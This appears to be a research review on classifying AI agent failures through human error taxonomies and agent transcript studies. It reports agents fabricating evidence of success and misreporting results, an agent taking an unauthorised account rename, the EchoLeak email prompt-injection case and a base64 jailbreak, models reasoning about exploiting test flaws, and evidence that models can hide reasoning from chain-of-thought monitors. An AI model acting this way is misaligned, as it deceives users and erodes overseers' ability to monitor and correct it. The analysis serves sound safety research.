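Labels based on symptoms can group failures with different origins. Wang and colleagues assigned the symptom "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. The failure began with a wrong decision in 16 of these runs, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. A check had failed in every run, but checking whether a fact had a source would have done little to help a team that was solving the wrong task.

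In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the belief that had led to the failure.

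Zhao and colleagues found a similar delay in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median run had 27 steps. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and become unrecoverable by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at a median of about step 16. In one run, the agent's command to enter a repository failed without printing anything. The agent took the lack of output to mean success and built a whole website in the wrong directory. An error message appeared only at step 23, when the agent tried to commit the files.

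A label for what happens late in a run can therefore describe a reaction to failure rather than its cause. Agents claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, but 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable. Fabrication is a serious fault in itself, so training agents to report failure honestly would be worthwhile, but it would rarely have made these tasks succeed.

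The main weakness of Wang and colleagues' study is that each transcript had only one annotator, a separate instance of Claude given written instructions and one finished example. The study therefore does not measure how often another reader would choose a different origin. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. Wang and colleagues expect that a human check might change some of the labels for the kind of error.

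Their comparison with the human labels is a lenient test, because it counts an origin earlier than the decisive step as compatible. The origin and the decisive step were within one step of each other in 66% of the shorter, automatically generated runs but only 45% of the longer, hand-crafted ones, where help with finding the error is most useful. The median is also early partly because the rule selects the earliest fault, and an annotator who knows a run failed can usually find something questionable in its first plan.

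Zhao and colleagues' results make the general pattern more credible because, after a model drafted the labels, two people reviewed every transcript and settled the final labels. The exact figures may not hold for current agents, since most of the Who&When systems ran on GPT-4o from 2024.

### Failures of the surrounding software

Some failures in these transcripts came from a crash rather than a model's decisions. While annotating Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the script running the experiment had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A text search of all 184 original Who&When transcripts found this crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted failures (45%) and in none of the 126 automatically generated ones, a result that doesn't depend on the model annotator.

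Of the 26 crashed runs, 25 ended with such an answer. In 21 of them, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web-browsing agent. An engineer who followed their labels might improve that agent's browsing and still see the same crash.

Crashes can also mislead a tester who reruns the task. If a filter rejects the same content every time, all runs end alike, even if the agents made different errors before the crash. If a server fails at unpredictable moments, the agent looks erratic even if its behaviour hasn't changed. Evaluators need to separate such runs before they count how often an error recurs. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs and set aside 1,197 that ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of problems with infrastructure and the software that ran the agents.

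*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that without such checks, a measurement error can pass for a model failure. It describes a test in which engineers keep the candidate the same, make a controlled change to the agent, the surrounding software or the environment, and see whether the failure stays with the candidate. It adds that failures often cross these boundaries. For example, an out-of-date document can lead to a plausible but wrong plan, which another agent then carries out faithfully. If the evidence fits several causes, it recommends recording the cause as unresolved.

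Agents may be at fault even when a run crashes, because an earlier error may already have made the run unrecoverable. In one of Barke and colleagues' transcripts, the orchestrator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned its next steps accordingly. At step 51, a content-policy block interrupted the run, and an unsupported final answer followed. Their automated diagnosis identified the block as the error, while the human annotators chose the invented download. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting runs ended by the software separately. This keeps the crashes in the record, which is useful because customers will encounter them too if a product runs on the same software.

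### One error carried through a run

The agent repeated the same false belief through all 81 turns of waiting, but it formed that belief only once, in one run. A rater who labelled every turn would record 81 matching errors, which would look systematic, like rifleman B's tight group of shots. On another attempt, the agent might have searched the directory and found the real Alex Turner. The repetition shows that the error persisted within this run, but not whether the agent would rename an account again.

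Like the rifle shooter's misjudged wind, an early error is therefore constant within one run but not from run to run. Suppose an agent swaps two digits of a customer number in one run out of 20, then uses the wrong number in 30 lookups. The failed transcript contains 31 wrong steps that all refer to the same customer, which looks like a consistent fault, but the agent made only one copying error across the 20 runs.

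Agents produce many such repetitions. In 24% of the failed runs Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent spent most of the time after the point of no return trying to fix the wrong problem, and these runs continued for a median of 21 steps after that point. In another 15%, the agent kept repeating the same approach, and the median was 17 steps.

A common calculation treats steps as independent, so if each is correct with probability p, all N are correct with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, this falls below one half at 69 steps. Wang and colleagues present the formula only as a baseline, because an agent can recover from errors and because one error changes the chance of the next. In figures they cite for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain part of this gap, since they cause both the first failure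 and the next. In another experiment they cite, researchers planted wrong outputs in a model's history, and its later accuracy fell even though it had the knowledge and the plan it needed. The tool-use runs in *Capable but Unreliable* show a similar pattern, in which one unusual tool call made another more likely.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. The numbers are invented. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03. A contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 and becomes clean again with probability r. The average contaminated stretch lasts 1/(0.05 + r) steps. If the agent never recovers (r = 0), the average is 20 steps, all stemming from one chance event. If r is 0.25, the average drops to 3.3 steps, and the probability of lasting 100 steps without failing rises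 from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information related observations carry. If n steps come from runs of m steps each, and any two steps in the same run have correlation ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. Ten runs of 40 steps give 400 steps. With a correlation of 0.2, these are worth about 45 independent observations, and with a correlation of 1 they are worth ten, one for each run. By the same formula, the 81 identical turns count as one observation. Runs of the same task are related as well, so Wang and colleagues advise treating each task as a cluster when estimating uncertainty.

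To find out whether an error recurs, an evaluator should therefore count the separate runs in which it arose, not the steps it affected within one run. A single run can also contain more than one original error. In 34 of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second fault that arose independently and also contributed to the failure, so correcting the first might not have prevented it.

Wang and colleagues also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the origin would have saved 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, they reasoned that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the restored agent would follow again. This is convincing for a defective task description, but for a plan that the agent wrote itself, it relies on the assumption that the agent would write the same plan again. They did not rerun the agents, and because a model's output is sampled,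 the next plan could have been different.

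## What human error schemes classify

An evaluator who has found the error in a failed run needs a set of types to sort it into. Psychologists and safety engineers have devised many schemes for human error, each covering a different aspect of it, so two different labels for one error can both be right. Few of the schemes directly address whether an error will recur, though one of their distinctions, between slips and mistakes, can seem to separate chance errors from systematic ones.

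### What the person intended

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) sets out a fuller scheme that also starts from intention. If the person did not mean to act at all, the act was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person meant to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip (the person carried out the plan wrongly) or a lapse (the person forgot part of it). If the actions went as planned but did not achieve their purpose, the plan was inadequate and the error is a mistake.

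Reason gives examples from medicine. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a kidney patient has made a mistake. The labels depend on what the person was thinking. If the first physician had believed that 5 milligrams was the right dose, the same prescription would have been a mistake, and nobody could tell the difference from the prescription alone.

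A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. Violations are rarely malicious and usually come from a wish to get the job done efficiently, according to *Managing Human Failures*, guidance from the oil and gas industry group HPOG. Investigators also often mistake poor training for a violation when the worker never learned the safe procedure. Reason adds that failing to follow a good procedure can be both an error and a violation.

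The line between slips and mistakes is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. One of Norman's classes of slip, errors in forming the intention, includes mode errors, in which a person does something that would be right if the device were in a different mode. The person intends the action, but only because of a false belief about the device, which comes close to having a wrong plan.

### Routine, rule or reasoning

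In 1983, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen classified behaviour into three levels by how it is controlled. De Montfort University's *Types of Error* summarises these levels. Skill-based behaviour consists of well-learned actions that run almost automatically. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule. In knowledge-based behaviour, the person has to work out what is happening, set goals and make a plan.

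To classify an error, an investigator asks whether the person was carrying out a practised routine, handling a problem they thought they recognised, or facing something new. Reason combines these three levels with the scheme based on intention. Slips and lapses belong to the first level, the skill level, and mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based. A family doctor who misses meningitis in a child with a fever during a flu epidemic has made a rule-based mistake. The doctor misapplied a rule that is normally good, and needs a reminder of the signs that rule out flu. A junior doctor who gives a kidney patient the usual dose, not knowing that it should be modified, has made a knowledge-based mistake.

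People use several levels at once. For example, a driver can reason about an unfamiliar route while changing gear automatically. An investigator therefore has to decide which level controlled the action that went wrong.

### The organisation behind the act

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for US naval aviation to record which levels of an organisation contributed to an accident. A coder first classifies the unsafe act as an error or a violation, then looks for preconditions such as fatigue or poor communication, for failures of supervision, and for organisational influences such as budgets or management pressure. One accident can receive codes at all four levels.

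*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives an example that shows why the upper levels matter. Operators deliberately loosen the tolerances on some equipment because managers have harshly penalised staff for reactor shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary. An HFACS coder would record a violation at the lowest level and the managers' policy at the highest. Disciplining one operator would leave in place the policy, which would push the next operator towards the same act.

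Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) argue in *State of science* that accidents in complex systems come from interactions between people and technology. They say investigators should therefore examine how the whole system failed instead of attributing the accident to one person's error.

### What an observer sees, and why it happened

Erik Hollnagel distinguished an error's visible form, or phenotype, from its underlying cause, or genotype. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) lists the nine basic forms in Hollnagel's 1993 scheme. A person can start or finish an action too early or too late, omit an action, jump ahead, jump back, repeat the last action or insert an unplanned one. These can combine into larger forms such as a "capture", in which several unplanned actions make up part of another sequence.

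An observer can identify an error's form by comparing the plan with a record of the actions. Finding its cause takes further investigation. HFIDTC (2003), a UK defence research centre, describes Hollnagel's later method, CREAM, in which the analyst looks for causes in the individual, the technology and the organisation.

Read and colleagues recount how Alphonse Chapanis, who later wrote about the two riflemen, investigated frequent crash landings of the wartime B-17 bomber in 1942. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical, sat next to each other and had to be operated in sequence. Under the heavy workload of landing, pilots retracted the landing gear instead of the flaps. The visible form of the error was a correct movement on the wrong switch, and its cause was the cockpit design. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge shape to the other.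 After this and related work on cockpit design, such errors almost disappeared.

Errors with the same visible form can have different causes. Reason expects omissions to be the most common type of error because they can arise at any stage of an action. A person may leave a step out of the plan, forget it while waiting for the right moment, skip it during execution or fail to notice its absence in a later check. The code "step omitted" is easy to assign, but an engineer cannot tell from it which of these stages to improve. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) criticises formal reporting systems because they typically record only the visible form.

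### Detection, understanding, decision and action

Other schemes divide a task into stages of handling information to find the stage that failed. Read and colleagues trace the approach to a 1962 taxonomy by Payne and Altman, who separated errors of input, mediation and output. A recent version is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. Analysts describe a human action and its context, then model the action with five functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and coordination between teams.

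Suppose a tank at a plant is leaking. The operator must notice the falling level, realise that it means a leak, choose to isolate the tank and close the correct valve. An analyst asks how each of these functions could fail. The operator might miss the reading, blame it on a faulty gauge, decide to wait or close the wrong valve. The NRC calls these cognitive failure modes, and the analyst uses them to calculate the probability that the whole action fails.

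The stages can be hard to tell apart in practice. NRC's definition of understanding ranges from automatic recognition to a deliberate effort to make sense of several pieces of information. When recognition is automatic, an observer may be unable to tell whether the person missed a signal or saw it and misread it.

A bus accident that Reason describes shows how the labels differ. In the summer of 1982, a bus in Wales lost its top deck when the driver tried to pass under a low railway bridge. Six people died. The driver normally drove that route in a single-decker, and told the inquest: "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus." The schemes would probably classify the crash as follows:

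| Scheme | Label | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and Reason (intention) | Slip | Why the usual routine took over that day |
| Rasmussen (kind of control) | Skill-based | Whether anything distracted the driver |
| HFACS (organisational level) | Skill-based error, plus any failings higher up | Who put a double-decker on the route, and with what warning |
| Hollnagel (form and cause) | Form: part of another action sequence. Cause: habit and a changed vehicle | How often the same change would lead to a crash |
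| IDHEAS-ECA (failed function) | Probably understanding | Whether the driver noticed the bridge at all |

None of the labels would tell the bus company whether another driver on the same route was likely to do the same.

### Are slips random and mistakes systematic?

Treating slips as random is plausible because a person who makes a slip has the right plan and will probably carry it out correctly next time, whereas a person who makes a mistake has the wrong plan and will follow it again until somebody corrects it. In Reason's example of a bad rule, a technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster had acquired the habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them, which could have caused the same fault on any job.

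Reason nevertheless calls it a myth that errors are random, and slips are some of the best evidence against it. About 40% of absent-minded slips are strong habit intrusions, in which a person carries out a complete, well-organised routine from another activity. The routine is usually one the person does often and has done recently, and it shares locations, movements and objects with what they meant to do. These slips are most likely in familiar surroundings, when something has captured the person's attention and the plan or the situation differs from the usual one. The Welsh bus driver's situation had most of these features.

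Norman's theory offers a mechanism for this pattern. A person stores each action sequence as a schema, a template with its own triggering conditions and activation level, and several schemas can be active at once. If the schema for a familiar routine is highly active and the surroundings match its triggering conditions, that routine can start instead of the intended one.

Slips also recur across people. Many pilots confused the B-17's switches, and redesigning the controls would not have helped if each error had been an isolated accident. Reason cites British studies which found that a very large proportion of incidents in which trains passed signals at danger occurred at relatively few signals. This suggests that the visibility and placing of those signals mattered more than the carelessness of particular drivers. But a signal on a busy line will have more incidents simply because more trains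 pass it, so investigators need to compare the number of incidents with the number of trains.

Mistakes can be erratic. Knowledge-based mistakes occur in new situations where the person has no rule to follow, and Reason writes that they take a wide variety of forms. Somebody working by trial and error may well try a different wrong solution on the next attempt. These mistakes still have some regularity, because people tend to fall back on whatever is familiar and resembles the problem, but their form is usually harder to predict than that of a habit slip.

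The 40% figure is a share of slips, like the share of juggling errors that involved 2/7. It doesn't measure how often habit takes over when the conditions are right. The Welsh driver might have driven a double-decker on the same road many times without trouble. An investigator could have predicted what error a driver on that route would make, but not the day it would happen.

A slip can therefore be systematic or random, and so can a mistake, depending on how often it recurs under the stated conditions.

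### Random, systematic and sporadic errors

Swain and Guttmann did classify human errors by their statistical pattern, as random, systematic or sporadic. They define an error as an action outside the limits a system can tolerate. Random errors come from a wide spread in performance, as with the first rifleman, and systematic errors come from a consistent bias, as with the second. A sporadic error is a rare outlier from someone whose performance normally varies little, such as a skilled marksman's occasional wild shot.

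The remedies differ by type of error. Engineers can reduce random errors by narrowing the spread of performance or widening the tolerances. For systematic errors, Swain and Guttmann recommend prompt, specific feedback, unless the bias is built into the system, as with a miscalibrated measuring device. They consider telling a skilled operator to be more careful after a sporadic error usually pointless. Instead, they advise collecting data from many operators and looking for the conditions under which such errors occur.

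A single error can have more than one of these components. In one of the handbook's examples, a technician sets a safety threshold on the high side to avoid needless shutdowns, and random variation occasionally pushes the setting past the safe limit. Suppose, for illustration, the settings have a standard deviation of one unit and the safe limit is two units above the correct value. A technician who aims for the correct value exceeds the limit about 2% of the time, while one who aims a unit too high exceeds it about 16% of the time. The bias makes unsafe settings about seven times as common, although random variation still determines which settings are unsafe.

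The sporadic class is the least stable of the three, because an error may be called sporadic only because nobody has yet identified the conditions that produce it. Swain and Guttmann's example is a maintenance worker who answers a phone call in the middle of a procedure, resumes at the wrong place and skips a step. Reason describes the same kind of error as a predictable effect of interruption, since people returning to a task may overestimate how far they had got. The error looks sporadic in one worker's record, but comparing interrupted procedures with uninterrupted ones can reveal a pattern.

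Woods and colleagues object more broadly to treating error as random, arguing that errors are "regular and predictable consequences of a variety of factors", including the demands of the task, the design of the equipment and the pressures on the people using it. Investigators should therefore keep looking for causes after labelling a failure "human error". They describe a new computer-based controller for operating rooms that users set up in a series of steps. The purpose of most steps was apparent from the device itself, but one step was unrelated to anything users could see, and staff frequently omitted it. Retraining each person who forgot the step would treat the omissions as separate memory failures, although they had a common source in the design.

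This example is convincing because the omission recurred at the same step, but the general claim is harder to test. Woods and colleagues concede that researchers know very little about the factors involved in some errors. They also warn about hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how foreseeable it was. This bias can also make an investigator too confident about a cause, because almost any accident has some unusual circumstance that seems to explain it afterwards. To show that the circumstance matters, the investigator has to examine other occasions when it was present, including those when nothing went wrong.

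### Putting numbers on the conditions

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at a task, so that engineers can include human error in calculations of a plant's overall risk. Swain and Guttmann define the probability of a human error as the number of times people made it divided by the number of times they could have made it. Both numbers are hard to obtain. Woods and colleagues cite Rasmussen's observation that incident reports count only the errors that nobody caught in time. Such reports also seldom record how often people performed the task correctly.

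Analysts therefore often start from published estimates and adjust them. According to HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, the available techniques assume that any task has some probability of failure even under the best achievable conditions, and that worse conditions raise it. Analysts call these conditions performance-shaping factors. In the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, they are called "error-producing conditions", and each has a maximum multiplier for the probability of failure. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) lists multipliers of about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure and 1.4 for boredom.

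The analyst first chooses a generic type of task, which supplies the base probability. For a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill, for example, it is 0.16. The analyst then selects the conditions that apply and judges how strongly each is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is:

error probability = base probability × [(M₁ − 1)A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1)A₂ + 1] × …

Here M is a condition's maximum multiplier and A is the analyst's rating of its strength. If A is 0, the factor is 1 and the condition has no effect. If A is 1, the factor is M.

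HFIDTC reproduces a worked example for a task with a base error probability of 0.003. The operator is somewhat inexperienced and must unlearn one technique to apply another based on the opposite philosophy. The operator also misjudges the risk, has conflicting objectives and suffers from low morale.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Strength | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
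| Opposite technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misjudged risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The probability of failure is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4 × 2.2 × 1.12 = 0.27, or slightly more than one failure in four attempts. Without the adverse conditions, the operator would fail about three times in a thousand.

In this model, the conditions account for the systematic part of error, and the random part is the variation that remains when the conditions are fixed. If 100 operators attempted the task under these conditions, about 27 would fail, but HEART cannot be used to predict which ones. The engineer can redesign the task to remove the need to unlearn the old technique without knowing why any particular operator failed. That change would divide the probability of failure by 6, to 0.045, so four or five of the 100 would fail.

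The model does not support assigning each of the 27 failures to a single condition. Removing only the opposite technique would prevent about 23 of them, and correcting only the misjudged risk would prevent about 19. These add up to more than 27 because the conditions multiply each other's effects, so either change would prevent many of the same failures.

HEART also helps show why habit slips can have a regular cause and still be rare. Bell and Williams propose adding distraction as a new condition with a multiplier of up to 4, which they found surprisingly small. For a task with a base error probability of 0.003, full distraction raises that probability to 0.012. A distracted person would still succeed about 99 times in 100, so a tester would learn very little from distracting someone once and seeing no error.

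There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Williams, who reviewed the evidence with Bell, was assessing his own method. They screened about 25,000 papers, abstracts and other sources, and found 180 papers that met their criteria. They concluded that 32 of the original 38 conditions needed no change, in some cases only because they found no new evidence against the original figure. Nobody has systematically studied conflicting objectives, the condition whose multiplier more than doubles the result in the worked example.

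The result also depends on the analyst's judgment. If another analyst rated the opposite technique at 0.5 instead of 1, its factor would fall from 6 to 3.5 and the final probability from 0.27 to 0.16. HFIDTC notes that analysts receive little guidance on these ratings and vary considerably in how they make them. In a validation study of HEART and two similar methods, the estimates of 23 of the 30 assessors correlated significantly with real error rates. This supports using such methods to compare tasks, but an assessor can rank tasks correctly and still misjudge every probability.

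HEART accounts for interactions between conditions only by multiplying their factors. For a task with a base probability of 0.16, full time pressure and complete unfamiliarity would give 0.16 × 11 × 17, or about 30, so analysts have to cap the result at 1. Woods and colleagues object more generally that human reliability analysis took its assumptions from the study of purely technical systems, and that these do not fit people very well.

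Whether the remaining error counts as random depends on which conditions the analyst lists. Bell and Williams also propose a new multiplier of 2.4 for the time of day, because people are most reliable at around four in the afternoon and least reliable at around three in the morning. The original HEART had no separate condition for the time of day, so an analyst who used it would have attributed some of the additional errors at night to chance, although changing the shift schedule might have prevented them.

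## Applying the human categories to agents

Some of the human schemes have already been carried over to AI agents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, took four of the functions that IDHEAS analysts apply to plant operators and used them to explain agent incidents, meaning events in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. They call a failure in any of these functions a cognitive error:

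- Observation: the agent fails to detect an input or to give it appropriate attention.
- Understanding: the agent fails to identify what its inputs mean for the task.
- Decision-making: the agent fails to weigh and choose properly among possible courses of action.
- Action execution: the agent carries out its chosen actions improperly.

Their example is a coding assistant that has to add the payment service Stripe to a web application. In an observation error, the assistant overlooks an existing endpoint (an address where the application receives requests) and plans a duplicate. In an understanding error, it doesn't realise that subscriptions need code that bills customers automatically at regular intervals. In a decision-making error, it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made components carry less security risk. In an execution error, it writes the code without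 adequate error handling.

The appendix divides the four functions into 17 subtypes, and some of the boundaries are debatable. It lists misinterpreting information as an understanding error and misinterpreting the user's intentions as a decision-making error. A user's request is also information, so a rater could put a misread request under either. The appendix also lists forgetting a goal as a decision-making error, although Reason would call it a lapse.

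The four categories leave out IDHEAS's fifth function, coordination between teams, which matters for multi-agent systems. In ten of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the problem began when a manager agent gave its group a garbled or substituted task description. The agents that received it may have observed, understood and decided correctly while working on the wrong task.

### Causes behind the agent's error

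Like HFACS, the framework covers the earlier causes behind an error. Ezell and colleagues divide these into system factors and contextual factors. System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent, and include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, and include vague tasks, broken tools and web pages with hidden malicious instructions.

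This division is more directly related to whether a failure will recur than the four functions are. In one of the paper's examples, a customer support agent normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. Sometimes a request limit blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Without a record of the blocked lookups, the generic replies would look random. A system factor is present in every run but doesn't necessarily cause a failure each time.

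A cause can fit both categories. A badly specified reward signal, for example, is part of the system but also encodes the task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to choose whichever category helps most in finding a fix. That is sensible for one investigator but risky for anyone counting incidents by category, because two investigators with different fixes in mind would record the same incident differently.

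### Categories without a human-like mind

Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour. They use words such as "understanding" without claiming to describe what goes on inside an agent, and they do not assume that agents have human-like cognition or that the four functions match what agents do. They intend the categories to suggest hypotheses.

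For example, some models refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when the same request is written in base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The paper classes this as an understanding error and compares it with a model's failure in other languages at tasks it can do in English. The comparison implies that other superficial changes to a request will also alter the response, and a tester can check this prediction without deciding whether the model understands anything.

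The defence works less well for other subtypes. An observer can see a "failure to take action" but can only infer "insufficient consideration of alternative courses of action", usually from the reasoning the agent wrote down.

Investigators therefore need detailed records. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep the following:

- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including prompts, visible reasoning and actions
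- the exact version of the model and system, with settings such as temperature and random seeds, so that investigators can reconstruct the incident
- the state of each tool before, during and after use, along with its errors and permissions

Their information-needs table links prompts and external information to contextual factors but not to cognitive errors. That seems too narrow, because nobody can tell that an agent overlooked a warning on a web page without knowing the warning was there. Benchmark transcripts usually contain most of this material, but public incident databases, which rely on news articles and voluntary reports, usually don't.

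Ezell and colleagues work through one case, an attack known as EchoLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's request, which would be an error of understanding. It may also have identified them and complied anyway, which would be an error of decision-making. Without the model's reasoning, which they ask for, Ezell and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They report no study of whether independent analysts would assign the same error categories.

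### Coding the renamed account

The problem remains even when the transcript is long. The run in which an agent gave its chat account the name of a colleague, Alex Turner, contains 98 agent actions, but only the rename and one misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Suppose raters have agreed to code the rename.

Under Reason's scheme, a rater first asks whether the actions went as intended. The rename would be a slip if the agent had meant to search for Alex Turner and typed the name into the wrong box. But that accident would more likely have changed one field than both the name and the username. The agent seems to have carried out its plan, and the rename is a mistake because the plan did nothing to reach the real colleague.

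It was also a violation if the agent knew it should not edit the directory. Wang and colleagues treat such edits as actions the task did not authorise. By that standard the agent lacked permission, but this does not show whether it took the limit into account when it acted.

Rasmussen's levels are harder to apply, because a rater cannot see what a model has practised in training. The agent may have improvised in an unfamiliar situation, which would make this a knowledge-based mistake. Or it may have made a rule-based mistake by applying a rule that often works in software tasks, which is to create whatever the task needs if it is missing, such as a folder. The two codes lead to different predictions. An agent that follows the rule would probably also invent a missing customer record, while an improvising agent might try something else next time.

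At the lowest level of HFACS, the coder must again choose between error and violation. At the higher levels, the coder would want to record that the agent had administrator rights it did not need. These could be coded as a precondition, because they are part of the working environment, or as a failure of supervision, because somebody granted them. A human worker's supervisor is usually easy to identify, but the agent's could be the user, the developer of the agent software or the designers of the benchmark. The ambiguity between the two codes is fairly harmless, though, because the repair in both cases is to remove the rights.

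Hollnagel's visible forms are the easiest to apply. Two of them accurately describe the failure, since the agent inserted an action that the task did not need and omitted a proper search of the directory.

Of the four functions, execution is easy to rule out because the rename succeeded. If the agent expected the renamed account to put it in touch with Alex Turner, it made an error of understanding. If it did not expect this but still chose the rename over a search, it made an error of decision-making.

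| Scheme | Code for the rename | Also defensible | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and Reason | Mistake | Violation | Whether the agent took the limit on its permissions into account |
| Rasmussen | Knowledge-based | Rule-based | Whether the agent also creates other missing things |
| HFACS | Error, with the rights as a precondition | Violation, with the rights as a failure of supervision | The agent's knowledge of the limit, and who granted the rights |
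| Hollnagel (form) | Inserted action | Omitted search | Nothing, since both are true |
| Ezell and colleagues | Decision-making | Understanding | What the agent expected the rename to achieve |

The later message to Mike Chen is even harder to classify. The agent may have missed the name in the conversation header (observation), mistaken the conversation for Alex Turner's despite the header (understanding), or selected the wrong person from a list (action execution).

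Wang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in a pilot, where their Claude annotators disagreed about what kind of fault had started a run. In response, they wrote a short decision tree that relies mostly on the transcript's contents. For example, a fault counts as a fabrication if the agent asserted a fact or result it had not observed, or passed a placeholder to a tool as if it were real. They still describe these labels as the hardest part of their protocol.

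### What a transcript can settle

One of their fabrications shows why such a definition helps. An agent passed the literal text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. Under Reason's scheme, this is a lapse if the agent meant to fill in the key and forgot, a mistake if it thought the text would work, and a violation if it knowingly faked the lookup. A rater who only has to decide whether the key was real can do so from the transcript.

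Action errors transfer well for the same reason. If an agent structures a tool call wrongly, the tool often returns an error message, and anyone can compare the call with the tool's documentation. Many observation errors are also visible, because a rater can compare a tool's result with what the agent wrote next. If the result gives a shop's closing time as 5 pm and the agent writes 6 pm, the agent has misread it. But if the agent never mentions the result, the rater can't tell whether the agent overlooked it or dismissed it. Wang and colleagues put misread and dropped observations in one class, which avoids the question.

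A misread or dropped observation took a median of 8.5 steps to become visible as a failure, compared with 5 steps for a fabrication. The first figure comes from only ten runs, so the difference may be due to chance. The mix of error types depended heavily on the system. Fabrications started 39% of the failures in CaptainAgent teams but only 7% in Magentic-One, so shares measured on one system are a poor guide to another.

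Violations can also be defined without reference to intention. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect. An evaluator can identify an unauthorised action by comparing it with the agent's permissions. On that definition, the rename was unauthorised if the permissions excluded it, whatever the agent intended. However, an agent that misunderstood a limit receives the same code as one that deliberately ignored it, although the first may need only a clearer instruction.

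### How far to trust the visible reasoning

Slips, mistakes and deliberate violations differ in what the agent intended. In most transcripts, the only direct statement of intention is the reasoning the model wrote before acting, often called its chain of thought.

An agent's written reasoning is worth reading. Ezell and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's models reasoned about exploiting flaws in a test before they did so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning works far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. But Ezell and colleagues also warn that written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produces a model's actions.

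Evidence from 2026 makes the warning more pressing. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassurance that models could not easily shape what they wrote in their reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined how training affects two abilities that could make reasoning less informative. The first, solving problems without writing out the steps, improved with some architecture changes and as base models got better at predicting text. The second, controlling what the written steps contain, can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

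The AI Security Institute came to a similar view in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on tests of models before release. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they anticipated. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

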